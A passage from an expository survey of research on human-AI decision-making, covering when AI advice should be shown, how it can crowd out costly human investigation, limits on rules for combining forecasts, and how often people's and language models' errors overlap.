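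Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas on each of two days, and the manager predicts 140 for both. The manager has heard about an open-air concert next door on the first day, and the best prediction for that day is 140. For the second day the manager has only a hunch, and the best prediction is 100. A manager who averages the two predictions says 120 for both days and is off by 20 each time. The best weights on the algorithm's prediction are 0 for the first day and 1 for the second. The manager's weight of one half equals their average, so all of the loss is discrimination loss, as defined earlier.

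The manager would do better to start from the algorithm's figure and change it only for facts the algorithm lacks, adding 40 for the concert and nothing for the hunch. To do this, the manager has to know which facts the algorithm uses. If the concert was already in the algorithm's calendar, the prediction of 100 includes its effect, and adding 40 counts it twice.

### Choosing when to advise without modelling the person

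Explaining people's mistakes in the radiologist study took a detailed model, but a designer who only wants to know when to show advice may not need one. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky reduce everything about the person to one curve, *V*(*x*), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing the AI's probability *x* that the answer is "true". The AI's probabilities must be calibrated. The curve already includes the effects of bias, knowledge and effort, so the designer doesn't have to measure them separately. Economists call such a quantity a *sufficient statistic*.

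If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should let it decide whenever this probability is greater than *V*(*x*), and otherwise ask the person.

The shape of the curve also determines how much detail about the AI's prediction to give people. Suppose an AI gives half of a set of statements a 24% chance of being true and the other half 81%, and that people shown these figures are right 73% and 79% of the time, or 76% on average. If the AI instead gave the overall average of 52.5% for every statement, people might be right only about 63% of the time, because the curve dips in the middle. When a curve is *convex*, meaning that it lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points, averaging the AI's predictions together before showing them can't improve people's accuracy.

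Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the curve in an online experiment in 2024. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. For each statement, they saw the estimated probability that it was true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access in the experiment. Participants could search the web, earned a bonus for accuracy and saw the right answer after each statement. These are some points on the curve.

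| AI's probability that the statement is true | People shown that figure | Following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% correct | 76% correct |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People with the AI's help were much more accurate than the AI alone when it was unsure, and slightly less accurate when it was confident. The overall accuracies don't show this difference, since people with the AI's help were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%. The curve was approximately convex, so the best policy was to let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to give people the other statements along with the AI's exact probability.

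In the second stage, the researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies and then tried all five on new participants.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No individual predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
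| People | One of three probabilities: low, middle or high | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | No individual predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |

When people had to judge every statement, seeing the AI's predictions raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and showing the predictions as three coarse levels worked as well as giving exact figures. Once the AI decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its predictions for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. As in the radiologist study, nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, with very little from combining two judgements on the same case.

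Having a computer combine people's own probabilities with the AI's would hardly have helped either. The best such combination was right 75.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the best policy in the table.

### The assumption behind the curve

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, whatever mixture of cases lies behind it. Amin and colleagues object that this typically fails in the situation they care about most, when the person and the AI share evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky agree, and give the extreme example of a person who always has exactly the same information as the AI. If the AI reports 50% because that information gives no indication of whether a statement is true, the person is right half the time. If it reports the same 50% for an equal mix of statements that the information shows to be true and statements that it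 shows to be false, the person is always right.

The assumption holds for a rational agent whose evidence is independent of the AI's, given the truth. It also holds for some people who reason badly, such as someone who always gives the AI's evidence a quarter of its proper weight, if their evidence is independent of the AI's.

In the experiment, every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result, which is good given that the first stage had tested only one of the five policies. The largest error was for the policy where people decided everything without individual predictions. They did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them. This slightly violates the assumption, but the researchers argue that it doesn't change which policy is best.

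But fact-checking was an easy test because people's judgements and the AI's were only weakly related once the truth was taken into account. Among statements that were all true or all false, the correlation was only 0.13 to 0.20, since people could search the web and the AI couldn't. Radiologists and an image model look at the same X-ray, and their judgements remained strongly related even among patients with the same diagnosis. The success with Wikipedia statements is therefore weak evidence that the method would work in radiology, and a hospital would need to run its own second stage.

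The same doubt affects the curve's most convenient use, which is predicting what will happen when the AI improves. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced GPT-4o's predictions with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from the middle of that year, without recruiting new participants. The best policy still left some statements to people, though far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This result is plausible, but if the newer AI can search the web, it will find many of the pages that participants found, and people's accuracy at a given probability may change.

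### Overconfidence or distrust

People in the fact-checking experiment would have done better to follow the AI whenever it was confident, so they gave it too little weight relative to their own judgement. They may have underrated the AI or overrated themselves, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

Suppose the sky looks dry but the alert, which is 80% accurate, sounds. The chance of rain is 42%, and the original commuter should take the umbrella. A commuter who thinks the alert is only 60% accurate puts the chance at 22%. Another correctly judges the alert's accuracy but thinks their own 70% accurate reading of the sky is 90% accurate, and puts the chance at 16%. Both leave the umbrella at home. Without the app, when the sky looks rainy, the distrustful commuter correctly puts the chance of rain at 50%, while the overconfident one puts it at 79%.

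Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used the same idea. They estimated how good people's own information was from the judgements people made without individual predictions, and then estimated how people combined that information with the AI's. People responded about as strongly as they should have to the AI's predictions, but far too strongly to their own information. The raw answers also showed signs of this. Of the statements that people called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false.

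This differs from the radiologist study, in which people gave their own judgement nearly the right weight and the AI's far too little. The tasks may explain the difference. After every statement, fact-checkers saw how the AI had done, whereas radiologists studied 50 examples beforehand and had to take the AI's accuracy largely on trust. The statistical models also differ. The fact-checking analysis, which the researchers hadn't preregistered, assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and that any effect of the AI on how carefully people looked is reflected in the time they spent and their use of outside sources.

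In training, evidence that the AI is accurate should help a person who distrusts it, but an overconfident person needs to see their own error rate. This may also apply to radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

### Advisers that learn how a person responds

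A developer can adapt the advice instead of retraining people. Amin and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict what people miss. This would reduce the overlap between its advice and what people already know, so they would count less information twice. For the commuter who reads the sky, the app would rely on pressure readings or distant radar instead of a photograph of the clouds.

A cruder approach is for the AI to exaggerate. If people give its evidence a quarter of the weight it deserves, it could state more extreme probabilities to compensate, but the exaggeration needed can be very large. To move a commuter who weighs evidence as a radiologist does from a 50% chance of rain to the correct 80%, the alert would have to seem about 200 times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one, when it is really 4 times as likely. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also warn that the benefit may wear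 off once people learn that the figures are inflated.

An adviser can also stay silent. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, object to the usual practice of advising in every case. They propose an algorithm that interacts with the user and advises only when this is likely to improve the decision. If such an adviser had learned that the commuter double-counts, it would never mention the sky, which would save the commuter 4.2 a day.

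Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, build a fuller version called REV-AI (reliable and value-maximising AI) for experts who make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. The system learns where a particular expert tends to go wrong and how likely that expert is to accept contradictory advice, given how confident the expert and the AI each are. It also accounts for the time the expert spends resolving a disagreement.

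A simplified calculation shows how these fit together. On a yes-or-no question where the two disagree, let *q* be the chance that the AI is right, *r* the chance that the expert accepts its answer, and *c* the cost of the expert's time, measured in right answers. If acceptance doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, the expected gain from speaking up is

$$r(2q - 1) - c.$$

Suppose *c* is 0.2. Advice that is right 80% of the time but that the expert accepts only 30% of the time gains 0.18 before subtracting *c* for the expert's time, so the AI should not give it. Advice that is right 65% of the time and accepted 90% of the time gains 0.27, so it is worth giving. A less accurate AI can therefore be the better adviser. But a high acceptance rate is dangerous if the developer has overestimated the AI's accuracy. If the expert still accepted 90% of the advice when only 45% of it was right,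 it would lose 0.09 even before subtracting *c*.

Wolczynski and colleagues found that their adviser added more value than conventional ones and avoided making experts' decisions worse. They tested it on real data sets, but the experts were simulated and responded to advice as the adviser's designers expected people to. With real experts, the adviser would need a record of each person's unaided decisions, confidence and reactions to past advice. That record would go out of date as the person learned when to trust the adviser.

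## When advice leads a rational person to look less carefully

Suppose the commuter can see the sky only by climbing to the roof, and counts the climb as a loss of 7. Without an app, the climb is worthwhile because reading the sky reduces the average loss due to soakings and needless umbrellas from 30 to 19.5, which makes the total 26.5 with the climb. The commuter then installs the noisy copy of the rain alert, which is right on 65% of days. Following it without looking at the sky gives an average loss of 22.75. Climbing would now reduce the loss by only about 6.2 on days with an alert and 0.9 on other days, both less than 7, so the commuter stops climbing.

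The commuter is better off with the app, because the total loss has fallen from 26.5 to 22.75. But the umbrella decisions are worse, because the loss from soakings and needless umbrellas has risen from 19.5 to 22.75.

*Gross utility* is the expected payoff of the final decision, and *net utility* is gross utility minus the cost of gathering information. Free information can't lower a rational agent's net utility, because the agent can ignore it, as the commuter could have ignored the alert and kept climbing. It can lower gross utility, though, if it leads the agent to look less carefully. People who bear the cost of gathering information themselves maximise net utility, while their employer may see only gross utility. The theory of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims began in 1998, studies how much such people choose to find out.

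### The cost of looking

Models of rational inattention usually set the cost of an investigation by how much uncertainty it removes. The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. If $\mu(x)$ is the probability of state *x*, the entropy is

$$H(\mu) = -\sum_x \mu(x)\ln \mu(x).$$

It is zero when the person is certain, 0.33 when one of two states has a 90% chance, and 0.69 when the two are equally likely. The cost is then

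$$\text{cost} = \lambda\,\big(H(\text{belief before}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{belief after})\right]\big),$$

where λ is higher for people who find investigation harder. In these models, people can choose any investigation they like, from a glance to an exhaustive search, and can concentrate on whichever distinctions matter most.

### Why accuracy rises with two states

In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) use this cost to study a person who must tell a good state from a bad one, with help from a machine that checks part of the evidence. As an illustration, suppose a doctor earns 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is about 0.72. The doctor does best to investigate until they are 80% sure of either diagnosis, and to decide immediately if they are already more than 80% sure.

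Suppose 30% of patients are ill, and a machine looks for a sign that every ill patient has. Forty percent of patients lack the sign, so they are certainly healthy. For the others, the chance of illness rises to 50%.

| | Doctor alone | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 80% | 88% |
| Healthy patients diagnosed as ill | 3.3% | 6% |
| Ill patients diagnosed as healthy | 16.7% | 6% |
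| Average cost of investigation | 0.080 | 0.083 |

The percentages are shares of all patients. Accuracy can't fall, because after the machine's input the doctor is either already more than 80% sure or keeps investigating until 80% sure.

With the machine, however, false positives nearly double. The doctor diagnoses illness in 30% of patients, up from 17% without it, and a fifth of these diagnoses are wrong in both cases. The doctor also works slightly harder on average, because the patients who still need investigation are now those whose diagnosis is most uncertain. If the sign instead meant a 90% chance of illness, the doctor would stop investigating altogether, and accuracy would still rise to about 97%.

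Boyacı and colleagues prove that the machine never lowers accuracy in their model, although it can increase false positives or effort. The result also holds when the doctor partly distrusts the machine, and when a third, inconclusive diagnosis is allowed.

It does depend on the freedom to choose any investigation. In an appendix, Boyacı and colleagues consider a person who can only buy a test that is right 70% of the time and costs 0.1. If the two states are equally likely, the person buys one test and is right 70% of the time. A free and accurate machine then settles the matter in one case out of six and raises the chance of the good state to 60% in the rest. At 60% another test is no longer worth more than it costs, so the person stops, and accuracy falls to 66.7%. (The person is exactly indifferent at 60%, but a machine that raised the chance to 61% would also reduce accuracy, to 68%.)

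Boyacı and colleagues consider this prediction "not credible" and treat it as a reason to prefer their own model. That seems too quick. A blood test or a trip to the roof can't be scaled down, so it isn't strange for the commuter to stop climbing.

### A general test for harmful advice

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, look for the conditions under which advice can never lower gross utility. Let $G(\mu)$ be the gross utility that a person reaches from belief *μ*, after choosing the investigation with the highest net utility. Advice replaces the original belief $\mu_0$ with one of several new beliefs $\mu_y$, which arise with probabilities $\alpha_y$ and average out to $\mu_0$. So advice does no harm when

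$$\sum_y \alpha_y\, G(\mu_y) \ge G(\mu_0).$$

Advice never lowers average gross utility, whatever a person's starting belief, exactly when *G*, the gross utility at each belief, is convex. If *G* is not convex, an AI can make decisions worse by moving people from some starting belief to two beliefs on either side of it, where gross utility is lower on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that with two states, *G* is convex for any actions and payoffs, provided that the cost is the average reduction in some measure of uncertainty and the person can choose any investigation. The payoff from deciding immediately is a convex function of belief. Where the person investigates first, they end at one of two beliefs, so a straight line between the curve's values at those beliefs replaces that part of the curve, which leaves it convex. In the doctor's case, accuracy falls from 100% to 80% as the initial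 chance of illness rises from 0 to 20%, stays at 80% until the chance reaches 80%, and then climbs back to 100%.

### How a perfect warning can make treatment worse

The guarantee can fail when there are three states. In Chen and colleagues' main example, a clinician decides whether to treat each patient. Treatment helps mild cases a little and severe cases a lot, but it harms the other 60% of patients. Not treating always has a payoff of 0, and λ is 1. An AI then flags every severe case and no others.

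| | Share of patients | Payoff from treatment | Treated without the AI | Treated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gross utility | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of testing | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net utility | 0.120 | 0.300 |

With the AI, the clinician treats the flagged patients and sends everyone else home without tests. Decision quality falls by about 18%, but the clinician's net utility more than doubles.

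Testing stops because patients without a flag are no longer worth testing. A third of them have the mild condition, so treating exactly those patients would add 0.33 per unflagged patient, but a test that identified them all would subtract 0.64. Rougher tests would also subtract more than they add. Before the AI, the same tests could find both mild and severe cases, and the large gain from finding a severe case made them worthwhile.

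This is a problem for measures that hold a person's existing decisions fixed. If the clinician kept testing the other patients as before, the flag would raise gross utility from 0.364 to 0.407. Guo and colleagues' complementary information value is calculated from the clinician's past decisions, so by that measure the flag would add 0.043. In use, the flag leads to a loss of 0.064, because the clinician stops testing the other patients and no longer has the information that the calculation assumes.

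The clinician's net utility rises here partly because the cost depends on entropy. Chen and colleagues prove that free advice never lowers net utility under entropy costs. But they also give an example, with different patients and a different signal, in which uncertainty is measured as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. There, advice reduces gross utility from 1.11 to 0.86 and net utility from 0.63 to 0.50. In these models, the cost of a test depends on what the person believes beforehand, so advice can raise the cost of a useful test. The clinician's original testing plan costs 0.48 without the advice, but would cost 0.66 on average after it. Ignoring the advice wouldn't bring the cost back down, so Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation doesn't help here.

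### Attention drawn to routine cases

Advice can also do harm by changing what people look for. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a triage worker sorts cases into three urgent categories and one routine category. A correct answer earns 30 for an urgent case and 5 for a routine one, and investigating a case takes a lot of effort (λ is 100). At first, 62% of cases are routine and the rest are split evenly among the urgent categories. The worker never chooses "routine", because even a poor guess among the urgent categories has a higher expected payoff.

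An AI then sorts the cases into two groups. A case has a 70% chance of being routine in the larger group, which contains 80% of the cases, and a 30% chance in the smaller one. The worker now calls most cases in the larger group routine and hardly investigates them. The percentages below are calculated from the example's payoffs and probabilities.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases sorted correctly | 40% | 19% |
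| Routine cases sorted correctly | 0% | 77% |
| All cases sorted correctly | 15% | 55% |
| Gross utility | 4.594 | 4.567 |
| Cost of investigation | 0.402 | 0.218 |
| Net utility | 4.192 | 4.349 |

Chen and colleagues call this *attention dilution*. Gross utility falls by only 0.6%, so the example is more useful as a warning about measurement. A manager who tracked plain accuracy would see it more than triple, even though the worker correctly sorted less than half as many urgent cases as before. Chen and colleagues recommend checking accuracy separately for each category and measuring how advice changes the follow-up work.

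Chen and colleagues prove that in sorting problems like this one, under entropy costs, advice can lower gross utility only if there are at least four categories and some correct answers earn a larger extra payoff than others.

### More informative and easier to read

Making the AI in these examples more informative can make decisions worse, unless it reveals the state completely. With complete information, the clinician treats exactly the right patients and gross utility reaches 0.600. But if the AI gives its severe-case flag for a randomly chosen share of patients and gives no advice on the others, raising that share from zero to 100% makes the advice more informative in Blackwell's sense while steadily lowering gross utility from 0.364 to 0.300. If the developer then replaces the flag with a full diagnosis for a growing share of patients, gross utility rises again, but it doesn't return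 to 0.364 until that share reaches about 21%.

Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues extend their model to a person who must also put effort into interpreting the AI's report. If interpretation takes enough effort, the clinician leaves the report unread, runs the usual tests and reaches 0.364. If it takes no effort, the clinician reads the report, stops testing and reaches 0.300. Partial reading can be worse than either ignoring the advice or reading it in full. In a numerical example with different payoffs, gross utility is 3.71 when the person ignores the advice, 3.47 when reading it takes no effort, and 3.45 when reading it takes an intermediate amount of effort. In the last case, the person takes in only some of the advice, but enough to discourage further investigation.

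Withholding information may therefore help. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, study a teacher who wants a student to answer exam questions well but doesn't care how much effort the student spends learning. Each statement in the exam is true, false or uncertain, and the student decides how much of the teacher's material to absorb. If learning takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some of the true and false statements as uncertain. If it takes more, the teacher should present uncertain statements as leaning one way. Either simplification can lead the student to pay more attention to what remains and answer better. With only two states, full information is always best, as in Chen and colleagues' model, although here the student's effort goes into absorbing the information supplied, not gathering more.

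### Do people save effort this way?

People seem to respond to whether extra information could change their decision. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) asked 156 students to guess whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of the jar's 100 balls matched its colour. Each student saw four random draws for free and could buy up to five more. The researchers varied whether the free draws came before or after the decision to buy.

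If the free draws come first and three of the four are red, the chance that the jar is red is 69%. One or two more draws can't change the best guess, so a rational student should buy either none or at least three. If the student has seen only two draws, both red, the chance is also 69%, but two free draws are still to come, so a single purchased draw could change the best guess. When more free draws were coming, students bought more draws if they already leaned towards one colour and fewer if the colours were equally likely. Both effects were in the direction the theory predicts.

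This suggests that the timing of advice matters, and that promising it for later can encourage people who already have a view to investigate for themselves. But the students paid money for a simple kind of evidence, and no AI was involved. For evidence about AI, Chen and colleagues cite the fact-checking experiment as showing that AI predictions can crowd out human effort.

Reduced effort alone does not show that the models are right, because someone who trusts an AI too much would also look less carefully. The reduction may also be harmless, since good advice can replace the work that people stop doing. Researchers would need to measure both how much people investigate and how good their final decisions are. They could also vary the rewards to distinguish a rational reduction in effort from too much trust. In the treatment example, if the payoffs from treatment counted for 26% more relative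 to the cost of testing, the clinician with the AI would test enough patients to bring the quality of treatment back to 0.364 on the original scale. A clinician who believed that the AI had found everyone worth treating would have no reason to resume testing.

The models also assume that the person knows how common each condition is, how reliable the AI is and what every possible investigation would cost. Entropy costs fit some kinds of work better than others, because they are low for confirming something that is already almost certain, whereas a laboratory charges the same for a blood test whatever the doctor expects it to show. The models treat each decision separately, so they leave out any skill that a clinician gains by testing patients and might lose by stopping. Chen and colleagues show that the harm in their two main examples persists after small changes to the numbers, but they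 chose those numbers to produce harm, so the examples can't show how often it happens.

### Whether saving effort is a mistake

The clinician who stops testing makes no mistake by the standard of the rational benchmark, because they know only whether the AI has flagged the patient, and nobody could earn more than 0.300 on average from that information alone. The clinician now chooses to gather less information, but the benchmark takes the amount gathered as given.

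Whether the choice is a good one depends on who bears the burden of testing. Continuing to test unflagged patients would raise gross utility by 0.107, but the burden of testing them is 0.141. If the burden is time the clinician would otherwise spend on other patients, and 0.141 is a fair measure of that time's value to them, the hospital should also want the testing to stop. If the burden is mainly tedium, the hospital may reasonably want the tests to continue, but then it should require them or pay for them. Telling the clinician to trust the AI less would be a poor remedy, because the AI's flags are always right.

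A participant in an experiment who is paid a few cents for accuracy may also sensibly accept an AI's answer without checking it. If the experimenter's payoff function leaves out the time checking takes, the experimenter may record this as over-reliance.

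## Choosing well without knowing how good the advice is

The clinician who stopped testing knew that the AI's flags were always right. The rational agents in the earlier models also knew the joint distribution, including how the AI's mistakes relate to the person's own. A commuter who installed a weather app yesterday knows none of this. Even with a published accuracy figure, the commuter would not know the most important part, which is whether the app makes its mistakes on the same days they do, as even an accurate app can. How well someone in this position can use the advice depends on what they are willing to assume and how much experience they can collect.

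### Two good forecasters and no safe rule

Suppose the commuter and the app each forecast the chance of rain, and both are calibrated. On the 34 days below, following whichever forecast is more confident, meaning further from 50%, does worse than following either forecaster alone.

| Days | Commuter | App | Weather | More confident forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | Rain | Dry |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | Dry | Dry |
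| 12 | 0% | 20% | Dry | Dry |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | Rain | Dry |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | Dry | Dry |
| 12 | 20% | 0% | Dry | Dry |

If the commuter predicts rain whenever their own forecast is above 50%, they are right on 29 days, and so is the app. Anyone who follows the more confident forecast predicts dry weather every day and is right on only 28. Averaging the forecasts does no better, because the average never rises above 40%. Someone who had kept a record of both forecasts would know that it always rains when one is 60% and the other is 20%, and could be right every day.

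Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that every fixed rule has this weakness unless it hardly combines the forecasts at all. Their theorem covers outcomes with two possibilities and forecasters who are each calibrated. The rule may use only the forecasts, must give the same prediction whenever the forecasts are the same, and earns a point for each correct prediction. Suppose such a rule is never less accurate than the *least* accurate forecaster, whatever the joint distribution. Then there is some forecaster *k* for whom

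$$C(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_k > \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \text{if } p_k < \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

whenever all the forecasts lie strictly between 0 and 1. Here *C* is the rule's prediction and $p_i$ is forecaster *i*'s probability. If $p_k$ is exactly 1/2, the rule may predict either outcome, as long as it always predicts the same one.

The proof constructs days like those in the table. It starts with forecasts at which the rule departs from the commuter's prediction, such as 60% from the commuter and 20% from the app, where the rule predicts dry weather. It rains on three days with those forecasts. The proof then adds two dry days on which only the commuter's forecast is the same and 12 dry days on which only the app's is the same, which keeps both forecasters calibrated. Over the 17 days, the commuter is right 15 times, while the app and the rule are each right 14 times.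 If the rule also departs from the app's prediction somewhere, the same steps produce days on which it does worse than the app and no better than the commuter. Over the two sets of days combined, the rule does worse than both, and a rule can avoid this only if it always matches the predictions of one of them.

The argument also works for unequal losses, like those in the umbrella problem, as long as each forecaster makes the best choice given their own forecast. It also depends on the rule being fixed. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whom to follow will, on average, match the mean accuracy of the two forecasters, which is never below the worse one's or above the better one's.

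The theorem doesn't show how often a rule fails, and averaging may do well in most real tasks. Under the quadratic rule, the average forecast can't have a higher expected penalty than the worse forecaster's. Over the 34 days, averaging reduces the penalty from 0.106 to 0.081 but makes the yes-or-no predictions worse.

A calibrated forecaster who is completely certain is always right, so one party can safely make the decisions while a second overrules it only when certain. A forecast of 95% isn't enough, because it is an average over cases that the first party may be able to tell apart. This rule is less useful in practice because people are often wrong when they feel certain, as the fact-checking experiment showed.

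According to Peng and colleagues, other methods for combining judgements succeed because either the judgements are independent or there is a record of how the judges perform together. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. But a radiologist and an image model looking at the same X-ray may not make independent mistakes.

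### When a person can be sure of a gain

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what someone must believe about an AI to be sure of gaining from it. A person estimates an unknown number *θ*, such as how far tomorrow's temperature will be from the seasonal average. The person's best estimate without the AI is *h*, and the AI's best estimate is *a*. Each depends on the truth and a normally distributed error.

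The person knows how accurate *h* is and how *h* and *a* vary together, since asking an AI for more forecasts costs little. They don't know how closely *a* follows the truth. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments, but running the experiments to check the predictions is expensive.

The person considers adding a fraction *b* of the AI's estimate to their own, giving *h* + *ba*. They want this to have a lower average squared error than *h* for every relationship between *a* and *θ* that they consider possible. Byun and Wilder prove that a positive *b* with this property exists exactly when

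$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h\mid\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. *δ* is the smallest covariance the person thinks possible between the AI's estimate and the truth, and *γ* is the largest possible covariance between the two errors. The fraction on the right is the share of the truth's variation that the person's own estimate misses. So the more the errors rise and fall together, the better the AI's estimate must be, or the worse the person's.

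Since the person already knows how *h* and *a* vary together, the condition simplifies to

$$\delta > \mathrm{Cov}(h,a).$$

The person must be sure that the AI's estimate follows the truth more closely than it follows their own estimate.

Suppose the temperature has a variance of 16 and the commuter's estimate explains half of it, leaving a squared error of 8. The app's forecasts also have a variance of 16, and their covariance with the commuter's estimates is 4. If the commuter is sure that the app's covariance with the temperature is at least 6, the *b* with the largest guaranteed gain is (6 − 4)/16, or 1/8. The table includes a case where the commuter's belief is wrong.

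| True covariance of app and temperature | Error with *b* = 1/8 | Error with the best *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.75 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 8.75 | 7.75 |

In the last row, the app mostly repeats the commuter's own errors, so moving towards its forecast makes the estimate worse. A commuter who knew this could still improve the estimate by moving slightly *away* from the forecast. Almost any new information is useful to someone who knows the joint distribution, but without it a person may not know which way to adjust.

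If the two errors are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, the estimates can agree only because both follow the truth. The condition then holds for any AI that is sure to follow the truth to some degree. If the errors may go in the same direction, the estimates could agree because of the truth or because of the errors, and the person can't tell which without seeing the truth. Byun and Wilder extend the sufficient condition to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. In these decisions, the person changes their own choice only when the AI's estimate justifies it under the most cautious assumptions.

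Insisting on a guarantee is stricter than maximising expected payoff. A commuter who can put probabilities on the possible covariances could sensibly use the app if their average is above 4, because the expected error depends only on that average, while accepting that the app might do harm. The guarantee matters more to people who have no basis for those probabilities, or for whom a mistake would be serious.

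### Shared mistakes in practice

Byun and Wilder then measured how strongly people's errors correlate with those of language models. The errors of expert forecasters and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.963 on 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench. The correlation between people's errors and GPT-5-mini's was 0.216 for the results of 43 survey experiments in social science.

They tried to reduce the overlap by changing the instructions, for instance by asking the model to predict and correct human errors. Only one of 12 combinations of instructions and dataset made the correlation negative. In that case, asking for contrarian predictions of the survey results brought it to −0.338. Combining those predictions with people's calibrated forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6%, compared with 3% under ordinary instructions.

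The figure of 0.963 is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters' errors are correlated even if their information is unrelated. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast was too low. For example, the commuter reads the sky with 70% accuracy, the rain alert is 80% accurate, and their mistakes are independent given the weather. If each gives the correct probability for its own signal, their errors still have a correlation of about 0.77.

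The ForecastBench data also look strange. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, while always answering 50% would give 0.25. Asking GPT-5 for an unreasonable prediction, the opposite of what forecasters typically say, cut its error from 0.451 to 0.216. Either the questions had very surprising answers or the scoring went wrong. The survey experiments are better evidence of shared mistakes, but if each supplied a single comparison, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5.

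The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three language models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But the correlation between the sky reading and the alert is at least as high.

Comparing which questions each source gets wrong avoids this problem. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The correlation between human and model mistakes was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A person is therefore likely to add more to one model's answers than another model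 would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a large set of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

People and models don't always make the same mistakes. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two small language models trained for the task and a panel of 48 experts judged 89 management pitches. The models and the panel were both right on 24 pitches and both wrong on 20. Only the models were right on 32, and only the panel was right on 13. The correlation between their mistakes works out to about 0.03.

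Even when people and models make different mistakes, someone has to know whose answer to use. In Shi and colleagues' study, choosing a correct answer whenever any source had one would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tested rules that picked the source using people's and models' stated or estimated confidence, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. They fitted the rules to training questions, then credited each combination with the rule that did best on the test questions. The average result was still 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

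Showing people the AI's suggestions also seemed to increase the overlap between their mistakes and the AI's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time alone but only 20.6% of the time when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet. This wasn't a randomised comparison. But if the effect is real, a developer who compares people's mistakes with the AI's before people start using it will overestimate how many of the AI's errors they will catch.

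### Accurate confidence that misleads

Someone with no record of how good the AI's advice has been might reasonably adopt a *monotone* policy, meaning that they become readier to take an umbrella as the AI's stated chance of rain rises and as their own feeling that it will rain grows stronger. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that the best policy may not be monotone, even when the AI is perfectly calibrated.

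An example from their proof, with illustrative numbers, shows how. Suppose only the six combinations below occur, all equally often. The table gives the true chance of rain for each.

| Commuter's own feeling about rain | App gives 40% | App gives 50% | App gives 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | | |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

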